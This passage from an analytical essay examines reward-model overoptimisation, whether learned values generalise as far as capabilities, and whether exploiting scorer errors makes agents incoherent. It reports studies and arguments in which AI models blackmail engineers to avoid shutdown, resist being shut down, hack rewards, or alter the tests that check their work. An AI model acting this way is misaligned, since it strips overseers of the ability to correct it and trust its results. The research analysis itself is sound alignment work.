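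The same rise and fall appears in some methods that have no separate reward model and instead train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

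### How much search a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer and larger models in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any number of answers.

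This peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, that rule explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets, compared with 57.1% for a rule in which the peak rises in proportion to M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The pattern also held when added random noise reversed a third of the labels.

A simple model led them to expect this. Suppose that the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Then for any policy with a KL divergence of at most K,

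average gain in V ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the ceiling for a perfect scorer from the previous section. The other part comes from counting the answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no information about any other answer. Even a policy that always picked the best of N known answers would gain no more than about s × √(2 × log N). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the base policy can't raise this ceiling, and each doubling of the data raises that threshold by at most one bit.

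So the amount of data limits useful optimisation, and the limit grows very slowly. This supports Millidge's conclusion more directly than the theorems that take the scorer's error as given. But the model assumes that learning about two answers reveals nothing about a third, which leaves out most generalisation. Reward models do learn general features of good answers, so the close fit is a little surprising and may have other explanations. For the smallest proxies, a rule based on log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, though √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger ones.

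The model also explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. Its ideal scorer gives each answer the gold score expected from the data, and a policy that maximises this score can't do worse than the base policy on average. The losses that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from proxies worse than this ideal.

Aouad and colleagues chose the best number of candidates using the gold scores. A developer who has only the proxy doesn't know where the gold score peaks, and will do worse by stopping too early or too late.

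In both studies, the proxies were language models that read an answer and output a single number. Some newer evaluators write their reasoning or a critique before scoring. This might move the peak to a higher level of optimisation, since such an evaluator could check an answer's claims one by one. It might also give a search new errors to exploit, such as wording that leads the evaluator to write a favourable critique. Neither experiment can show which effect is larger, nor would higher accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

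### Repeated sampling with an imperfect checker

When a program can check answers, developers often generate many attempts and return one that passes. A pass-or-fail checker produces a different curve from a reward model because no answer can score higher than one that passes.

Suppose the base policy gives a right answer with probability p. The checker passes every right answer, but also passes a wrong one with probability f. If the program returns the first answer that passes, the chance that it is right is

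p/(p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer passes, but they don't improve the answers that pass.

If f is 1% and the base policy is right 20% of the time, about 96% of the answers that pass are right. On a hard problem where the base policy is right once in a thousand attempts, only 9% of the answers that pass are right. A thousand attempts will almost certainly produce an answer that passes, but it will probably be wrong. About one attempt in 91 passes the checker, which is 6.5 bits of selection. Picking out the right answers would take about 10 bits, and searching longer can't provide the other 3.5.

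This flaw can make the extra attempts wasteful or harmful, depending on how bad a wrong answer is. If a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, V rises to a plateau. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the answers returned on the hard problem are worth −0.82 on average, so every extra attempt lowers V. On the easy problem, extra attempts are worthwhile with the same checker. A developer therefore can't decide how many attempts to allow from the checker's error rate alone. The danger is greatest on problems the system can barely solve, where developers are most tempted to allow a long search.

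The formula assumes that wrong answers pass at a fixed rate. Training against the checker changes that rate, because it makes every passing answer more common, including the wrong ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) also points out that a checker which looks only at the final answer can't distinguish a sound derivation from a guess with invented reasoning. If V includes the reasoning, even a checker that never accepts a wrong final answer has a high error rate. A coding agent may also be able to alter the tests used to check its work.

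### Training, selection and prompts

Developers can search against a score by training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, or rewriting its prompt and keeping whichever version scores best. Wahi compares these methods in an exact calculation with five possible outputs and two flawed scorers.

| Output | Base probability | V | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
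| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy has an average V of 0.31. Scorer A greatly overrates the two rarest outputs. With this scorer, best-of-n reaches its highest V, 0.68, with eight candidates. Its V is below the base policy's by the time there are 100 candidates, and ends near 0.10 as output e dominates the selections. The stand-in for training, which can shift probability freely among the outputs, peaks at a V of 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried. The stand-in for prompting, which can shift probability only in one direction and by a limited amount, never concentrates entirely on e and ends with a V of 0.60.

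Scorer B's worst error is on output a, which the base policy already produces half the time. Best-of-n and the training stand-in now make V worse from the start. The restricted prompt doesn't help, because it can easily reach the overrated output, and it ends with a V of 0.04. Limiting how far a method can move therefore helps only against errors on outputs the base policy rarely produces.

The five outputs are invented, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs. Wahi also reports that in a production system, a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate given by an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its intended task, had not changed.

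### Gold models are not people

The best curves of overoptimisation use a model as V, and that model has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten candidates, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a passage about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a passage about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore ranked the answer from the longest search as the best of the three, though most people would disagree.

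Errors that the proxy and gold models share don't show up in the curves. If both overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising as answers get longer, and this will look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. They also distinguish the errors they measured from the gap between the labels and what people really want. In one earlier project, a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback would also give the fake grasp a high score.

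Both problems suggest that the measured peaks come later than the true ones, because the measurements miss part of the error in U. Some evidence suggests that the decline itself isn't an artefact of using a model as the judge. Huang and colleagues graded school mathematics with an answer key, and best-of-n still lowered accuracy with the weakest reward model, though not with the strongest ones. For a good scorer on a suitable task, the peak may therefore lie beyond any search that developers would run.

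### When the evaluator is retrained

These experiments keep U fixed, whereas developers often collect new judgements and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would predict. Suppose developers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model after each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total is k times the gain from a single round of length d/k:

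gain in V = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With k rounds, the peak is then k times as far from the base policy and k times as high, so ten rounds would allow ten times the gain. The researchers say this can't continue for ever, because the formula breaks down for very short rounds. They derived the predicted k-fold scaling from assumptions and did not test it.

Tseng and colleagues tested a similar process in Go. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an opponent to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. With modest search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the opponent it had trained against and all earlier ones. But the final opponent, trained with 26% as much computing power, won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. Another opponent, trained with less than 5% as much, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Retraining made KataGo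 harder to beat, especially when it searched heavily, but did not remove the blind spot.

Go is a severe test because the attacker could look for any weakness. A chatbot developer's task may be easier because the search itself produces the answers that need new labels, but people still have to recognise that those answers are bad. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other over many rounds, they can settle on shared blind spots. In the Go experiment, everyone could see who had won, so a mistake became obvious as soon as an opponent exploited it. Finding the mistakes took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

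## Whether a utility model generalises as far as the agent's other abilities

A more capable agent considers plans unlike anything in its training data, so its utility model has to score outcomes that nobody has labelled. Millidge's limit on optimisation power matters early if the utility model generalises less well than the agent's other abilities, and hardly matters if it generalises better. Millidge first argued that the two would generalise roughly equally well, and later that the ability to judge outcomes would generalise better. Some prominent pessimists about AI expect an AI's values to generalise less well than its other abilities.

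### The same kind of network

In his original argument, Millidge says engineers would build a utility model by training a deep neural network on labelled examples, much as they train the networks an agent uses to make sense of its surroundings. Because both kinds of network share an architecture and its constraints, he expects them to improve at about the same rate when developers scale them up. He also thinks neural networks suit the task because they handle concepts with fuzzy boundaries well. His example is GPT-3, an early large language model, which had a decent grasp of common-sense morality.

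In a footnote, he acknowledged that utility models might generalise much worse than this, either because there are too few examples of utility or because utility functions are inherently hard to model. He saw no clear evidence of either problem and thought the shared architecture made both less likely.

The shortage of examples is a serious problem because how well a network generalises depends on its data as well as its architecture. An agent that predicts what its camera will show next finds out a moment later whether it was right, but a human usually has to judge whether an outcome was good. If an agent acts 10,000 times in an unfamiliar field and people rate one result in a thousand, it gets 10,000 checks on its predictions and ten on its utility model.

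An agent's past success or failure can also distort its utility model. Millidge describes an agent that is bad at its task and so receives almost no reward. Its reward model may learn that everything is bad, and the agent then rejects actions that would have worked. An agent that consistently does well may learn that everything is good, including bad states, and its performance eventually declines. More exploration helps with both problems.

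Millidge also says that a utility model that can't grow will eventually limit the agent's capabilities. He doesn't explain how, but it could happen if an agent learned enough chemistry to design a thousand new drugs while its utility model gave them all the same score. The agent could then do no better than pick one at random, so the extra chemistry would be wasted. An agent that proves theorems would not have this problem, because a proof checker works just as well on new theorems as on old ones. For other goals, developers would need a process that lets the utility model grow, and Millidge wonders whether an agent could keep its utility function stable indefinitely while the model grows.

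### Why values might fall behind

In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training corrects beliefs much more reliably than values. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training on those errors corrects the belief (in his phrase, "reality hits back"). But a wrong utility function that agrees with the intended one on every training case produces no errors to correct. Many different functions fit the same cases, and nothing that happens later favours the intended one. He concludes that once an AI's capabilities start to generalise far, they generalise further than its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its designers intend.

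Yudkowsky also points out that human raters make systematic errors. A model that predicts their ratings perfectly will therefore give high scores to whatever would fool them, and generalising well only extends those errors to new cases.

His colleague Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that training on almost any task pushes a system towards the same skills, because many different tasks require the same ways of thinking accurately. Those skills don't determine the goal they serve, and he sees no comparable pressure towards the goals designers want. He imagines developers who train an AI to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and also to let its operators shut it down. When the AI becomes far more capable, it keeps thinking accurately because that is useful for any goal, but it stops being willing to be shut down because that would interfere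 with nearly every goal.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and this produced appetites for things like food and sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept those appetites and invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

This is a single case, and people disagree about what it shows. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes summarises a reply by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that humans have not gone extinct and that most people still want to have children. Byrnes thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it. One of his readers suggested that human drives differ in responding to simple sensory cues such as sweetness. A reward model that responds to concepts might generalise much better.

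### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

Millidge replied to the pessimists in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), after reading a paper's conjecture that reward models usually generalise better than the policies they train. Most of his reasons are versions of the idea that judging is easier than doing. People can often tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about. Young children know what they want well before they can get it. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. He also thinks people's problems rarely come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.

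These comparisons mostly leave out the effect of search. Someone judging a hypothetical situation isn't usually judging one that was picked from a thousand candidates because it looked good. A proof checker stays reliable under that kind of selection, but a learned judge may not. Millidge accepts in his reply that reward models may still have weaknesses that a policy could find if developers train it directly against the model without restraint.

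Another of his reasons is that a reward model is often just a small layer on top of a large language model, and developers seldom put much effort into training it. The small layer gets most of its ability from the large model's internal representations, so this doesn't show that judging is easy. It does support his earlier view that the two abilities will keep pace, since a better language model should improve both. But larger reward models withstood more search in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so developers can't assume that a small one is good enough.

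His remaining reason is that an agent unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually lose little. An agent unsure how the world works can't achieve much by assuming the worst. However, this caution protects only against errors in judgements that the utility model marks as uncertain.

If Millidge's later view is right, his original conclusion matters less. The accuracy of the utility model would still limit how well the agent could do by V's ranking, but the agent's knowledge or planning ability would usually limit it sooner. The utility model would be the main constraint only where search concentrates on that model's errors.

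### What each side has to assume

Millidge's reasons mostly concern whether an AI can judge outcomes by human standards. Soares could accept that it can, because he is worried about what the AI will pursue. He says in a footnote that a language model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is. Similarly, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that AIs' confusion about what their supervisors want isn't the main obstacle.

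The kind of planner Millidge describes partly closes this gap, because it uses its utility model to choose which plan to carry out. If that model captures human values accurately, the planner acts on them. A chatbot that learns its behaviour as a whole could understand human values just as well and still not act on them.

Byrnes traces much of the dispute to assumptions about supervision. The optimists assume that people can give an AI a robust motivation to be helpful, and that this motivation will cover things nobody can do yet. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he certainly opposes making one. An AI that isn't sure what people want can also ask them.

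The pessimists imagine an AI that learns with little supervision. It generates ideas, keeps those that hold up and builds on them, and each round gives it new concepts and options. At every stage, it can use experiments and logical consistency to check whether its ideas are true, but there is no similar test of whether the results are good. A motivation that worked with the old options may fail with the new ones.

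Byrnes leans towards the pessimists, but one of his observations supports Millidge's view. He points out that mathematicians built their subject without computer proof checkers, using a trained sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together. This sense can improve with practice, even without an answer key. If abilities in fields such as law or military strategy also depend on a learned sense of what is plausible, errors in that sense will limit those abilities too. Values would then be less of a special case than the pessimists suppose.

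Millidge's argument therefore requires that the utility model control the agent's choices and that people supply enough new labels as the agent enters unfamiliar situations. Soares's argument requires that the agent's goals keep guiding it effectively after they stop matching the intended ones. If those goals also stopped guiding it effectively, the result would be closer to the malfunction Millidge expects than to the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

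Current experiments can test Millidge's claim more easily than Soares's, because Soares expects AIs to do increasingly well on alignment tests until their capabilities jump. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

### Reward functions that fail a new learner

One way to test how well a learned reward function generalises is to freeze it and use it to train a new agent from scratch. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), McKinney, Duan and colleagues did this on simple simulated tasks. They first trained an agent and a reward function together, fitting the reward function to comparisons of the agent's behaviour. They then trained new agents on the finished reward function and scored them by the true reward.

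McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent practised in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each length of practice, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new agents on each. With more practice, the original agents performed better but the new agents performed worse. They think this happened because, with eight million steps of practice, nearly all the comparisons were between stretches of good behaviour, so they gave the reward function little information about the bad or middling behaviour that a new agent starts with.

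They also used a small world with two rooms, where an agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, and the learned reward function sometimes gave falsely high rewards there. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but nearly as many did much worse and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward networks solved the problem, because the falsely high rewards were lower in the average than in a single network. Averaging hardly changed how well the original agents did, so testing only those agents would not have shown the improvement.

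The tasks were very simple and a program generated the preferences, although an earlier study had found similar failures in Atari games. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test on reward functions that its method had corrected using feedback. New agents did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance declined when the new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used to correct the reward function. They recommend training for the same number of steps, which means the reward function can safely support only about as much optimisation as was applied while correcting it. This limit is close to what Millidge's conclusion predicts.

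### Unfamiliar wording and test scores

*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models for chatbots by rewriting their inputs in ways that should not change which answer is better. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), its 28 kinds of rewriting include paraphrases, translation into another language and back, and changes aimed at code, mathematics or safety questions. Even small changes made leading reward models much less accurate, and some models scored significantly worse than chance.

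If two wordings of an answer are equally good, any difference between their scores is an error, so a search that picks the highest-scoring wording raises U without improving the answer.

The researchers also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one set of difficult chat questions, and also helped with other kinds of rewriting. So the right training can make reward models generalise better than the usual training does. These results don't settle whether reward models generalise less well than chatbots, which can also make mistakes when the wording is unfamiliar. Settling that would require testing both on the same inputs.

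Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers the same way as V. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its questions from several fields predicted well how a reward model performs in best-of-n. In reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary for good results but not sufficient, because they also depended on the training set-up. This may be partly because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the differences between them.

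Another reason is that benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the training prompts or the policy's answers differ substantially from the benchmark's. McKinney and colleagues cite a study by Bai and colleagues in which a reward model became worse at predicting which of two answers people preferred as its scores for those answers rose. The model was therefore less accurate on the kind of answers that a search for high scores would select.

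### Values trained into a model

Developers also try to train good values directly into a language model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas, where a model might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. Nearly all of the data Anthropic had used to teach it good conduct came from ordinary chats in which the model did not use software tools as an agent. The researchers think this gap largely explains the misbehaviour. It resembles the shortage of utility data that Millidge worried about.

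They then trained the model on different kinds of examples.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

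The advice data is very different from the tests, because the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did best overall on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

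Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and say the methods may become less effective as models grow more capable. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training encourages that.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical training in good behaviour could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they trained on first. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the same examples fit many sets of values, but it also gives developers a way to influence which set a model learns. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Training on documents about well-behaved AIs improved behaviour in cases close to those documents, but not in more realistic tests of chatbots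 and agents. In those tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in notable ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. He says Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, partly to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. That is hard to guess from the training data alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, training on examples of giving advice improved results on the broader audit more than training on examples that closely resembled the tests.

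These studies concern values trained into a language model, which has no separate utility model for a planner to consult. They therefore bear more directly on Soares's claim about what an AI will pursue than on Millidge's claim about utility models. However, Kutasov and colleagues also tried using a separate reward model to choose training examples of resisting temptation. This worked even worse than asking a language model to filter out examples of misbehaviour. They believe that the reward model, like Claude, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in these situations. If so, the model that judged and the model that acted had a similar weakness, as Millidge's original argument would predict.

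## Whether exploiting errors makes an agent incoherent

Millidge's limit on optimisation power depends on the third step of his argument. There he claims that a planner which exploits errors in its utility model is fitting noise, and so can't coherently take the argmax.

The commenter who objected that maximising any utility function is coherent gave the example of a broken function that has come to reward only certain sensor readings, which AIXI could pursue consistently for ever. The commenter conceded that a very discontinuous function might make an agent act erratically, but saw no reason why every broken function would.

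Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "noise". A statistician who says that a model has fitted noise means that its errors have no pattern behind them. Those errors are fixed in the model's weights once training ends, so the model repeats them whenever it scores the same plan. "Noise" can also mean an error that differs each time a plan is scored, which would make an agent change its mind for no reason. Millidge's conclusion requires the second kind of error, whereas a planner that searches against a trained network mostly exploits the first.

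### Four meanings of coherence

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if one fixed utility function can represent all its choices. People also use the word for three other properties, and an agent can have some of these four properties without the others.

Coherence can also mean stability over time. A company that changes strategy with every new chief executive may choose consistently in any given year and still abandon most of what it starts. People also call an agent coherent if they can describe its goal briefly, as they can with a thermostat but not with a large company. Finally, coherence can mean that an agent behaves in much the same way each time it faces the same task. A good poker player deliberately varies their play, because opponents could exploit a predictable strategy.

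A thorough planner with a frozen utility model chooses consistently, keeps the same goal and behaves the same way in every run. But nobody could describe its goal briefly, because U consists of V plus a huge number of accidental errors. Its designers might see it do well on some tasks and behave absurdly on others, with no common theme to the absurd behaviour. This is probably the most charitable reading of Millidge's third step. But it doesn't support his fourth, because an agent can pursue a goal effectively even if nobody can summarise it.

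### Fresh errors and frozen errors

Suppose an agent has two equally good plans. At every step it rescores both, each score contains a fresh normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and changing plans costs 0.5. The agent changes plans whenever the other one scores more than 0.5 higher. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √2, so

chance of switching = Φ(−0.5/√2) ≈ 36%

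where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Over 100 steps, the agent switches about 36 times and pays about 18 in switching costs, for no benefit. If each plan takes ten uninterrupted steps, the agent has less than a 2% chance of finishing a plan it has just started.

If the agent instead has a single learned function whose errors are a thousand times larger but fixed, it picks the plan that the function overrates more and never switches. So the size of the errors affects how wrong the agent's goal is, but the agent becomes erratic only if the errors change between scorings.

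Real errors may be partly frozen and partly fresh. If each part makes up half the variance, the agent switches at about 18% of steps on average. Fresh errors do less damage when one option is clearly better. If one plan is really better by 2 and all the error is fresh, the agent switches at about 7% of steps and spends about 96% of its time on the better plan.

Fresh errors are also easier to remove. If the agent scores each plan 16 times and averages the results, it switches at only 8% of steps. Averaging does not reduce frozen errors, because all 16 scores contain the same mistake. Developers can therefore remove much of the agent's erratic behaviour without bringing its goal any closer to V.

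### What makes real planners inconsistent

Some scorers are noisy by design. A language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring may reason differently each time. A frozen network can also be noisy in effect if small changes in its input cause large changes in its score, as happens when reward models respond to harmless rewording. An agent's description of its situation changes a little at every step, so the errors in its scores may change too. This is roughly the case the commenter conceded.

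An agent can also become inconsistent if its utility model keeps learning while it acts. Suppose the agent exploits an error, people label the result as bad, and the model corrects itself. The agent then moves on to the next error, and may leave projects half-finished. A model that keeps learning fits Millidge's description better than a frozen one does. But an agent can keep learning and still be coherent if it takes its future learning into account when it plans, as Dewey's value learner does.

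The planner can be inconsistent even when the scorer is fixed. If it draws new candidates at every step and discards the old ones, it will probably find a different overrated plan each time. Keeping just the current plan among the candidates is enough to make changes increasingly rare, because the planner then switches only when it finds a higher score. With searches of equal size and no ties, the chance that the kth search beats all the earlier ones is 1/k, so the planner will change plans about four times in 100 searches and about nine times in 10,000.

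Some evaluators compare two options directly without scoring either. Even with no randomness, they can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Separate scores can't produce this cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. A planner that relies on direct comparisons like these doesn't have a utility function in the strict sense.

None of these causes requires a planner to exploit errors, and a planner can exploit errors without any of them. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, though it may hold for particular designs, such as an agent that replans from scratch against a noisy or changing scorer.

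### Money pumps and the cost of consistency

If inconsistency wastes resources, capable agents might be expected to become consistent. The usual reason for expecting this is the money-pump argument. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the example of an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It has lost three pence and gained nothing, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. The agent that keeps switching plans drains its own resources even without a trader.

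Millidge replies that consistency requires too much computation. As the world gets more complex, the number of situations an agent would have to rank grows almost exponentially. He compares this with logic, where no real reasoner works out everything that follows from its beliefs, yet people rarely exploit the gaps. A would-be exploiter also needs a lot of computation to find a profitable series of trades, and the agent can stop dealing with anyone it keeps losing to.

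Bales largely agrees. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Such a person could often do just as well with lies, threats or a better understanding of the stock market, and consistent preferences protect against none of these. He points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Yet companies whose boards vote this way survive in highly competitive markets.

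He also identifies a less obvious problem, which arises when an AI with cyclic preferences designs its successor. A consistent successor would have to reverse at least one of those preferences, so it might spend resources to get A instead of C when the original AI prefers C. The original AI therefore has a reason not to build a consistent successor.

Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push advanced AI towards approximating a utility maximiser, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. This allows for some incoherence but gives little support to Millidge's fourth step. If an agent keeps an inconsistency because it does little harm, that inconsistency can't limit the agent's power much. An inconsistency could be a serious limit only if it did the agent great harm and removing it would leave the agent even worse off.

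### What coherence theorems prove

Writers on AI safety often cite coherence theorems as proof that capable agents will maximise expected utility. The theorems Bales discusses start from four conditions on preferences.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, even if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
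- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that the agent gets the same thing otherwise.

An agent that meets all four conditions will act as if it maximises expected utility. The theorem doesn't show that a capable agent will meet them, or that it will lose anything if it doesn't. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent that violates a condition can be led into a sure loss, but Bales reports that nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however small. This may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

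Completeness is also in dispute. Suppose an agent can't compare A with B, and A− is slightly worse than A. A trader might persuade it to swap A for B and then B for A−, leaving it worse off. But the agent can avoid this loss without ranking A against B, by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Thornley (2023) argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that no money-pump argument for completeness works for AI agents. Bales suspects that one does work for his purpose, which is to predict an AI's behaviour rather than to establish how it actually makes decisions.

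This dispute matters little for a planner with a fixed learned function. The function gives every option a number, so the planner's preferences are already complete and transitive, however inaccurate the numbers are.

Bales raises a different problem, that any behaviour can count as maximising utility. The fruit trader, for example, may value a banana most at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. An observer can always invent such a utility function afterwards, even for the agent that keeps switching plans. With a frozen scorer, the commenter's objection doesn't have to rely on a function invented afterwards, which would make it empty. An observer could record the scores first and use them to predict what the agent will choose, so the consistency belongs to the agent and not just to the observer's description of it.

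### Whether AI systems fail consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail the same way each time or differently. They ran models on the same tasks many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the random part. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". Suppose a self-driving car should stop at a line. A car that always stops 3 metres too late has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A car that stops at the line on average, but with a standard deviation of 3 metres, has the same total error, all of it from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

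The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This was also true between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, they were more random, but that trend was noisy.

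In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that their aim improved faster than their reliability. This resembles the malfunctioning agent that Millidge expects. Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

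In Hägele and colleagues' analysis, however, the errors that concern Millidge belong to bias, the consistent part of a model's error. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended, which is the gap between U and V. They believe their tasks contained no meaningful amount of this gap. Where a training objective is badly specified, they worry that the gap will come to dominate as models become more capable, because the other sources of error shrink. They therefore recommend paying relatively more attention to reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward without doing what its designers intended.

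The study drew heavy criticism. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objects that the study's measure would rate a model as highly incoherent if its errors were mostly random, even if those errors were tiny and the model almost never failed. It also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on model size. One of the study's researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team also revised its blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors.

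The link with longer reasoning may have a simpler explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short plausible argument might support only one or two possible answers, while a long one could support almost any. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

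Failures that look random across runs could also come from organised behaviour within each run. An agent that chose a new goal at the start of every run and pursued it skilfully would have high error-incoherence. One reader of the first critique doubted that such an agent would be stable, because an agent that could lose track of its goal between runs would probably also change goals in the middle of a task and fail to pursue any of them effectively.

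### The measured preferences of language models

Researchers have also tested for consistent choice directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented the options in both orders, then fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a noise level σ:

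chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The switching example uses the same formula, with a gap of −0.5 and both noise levels at 1.

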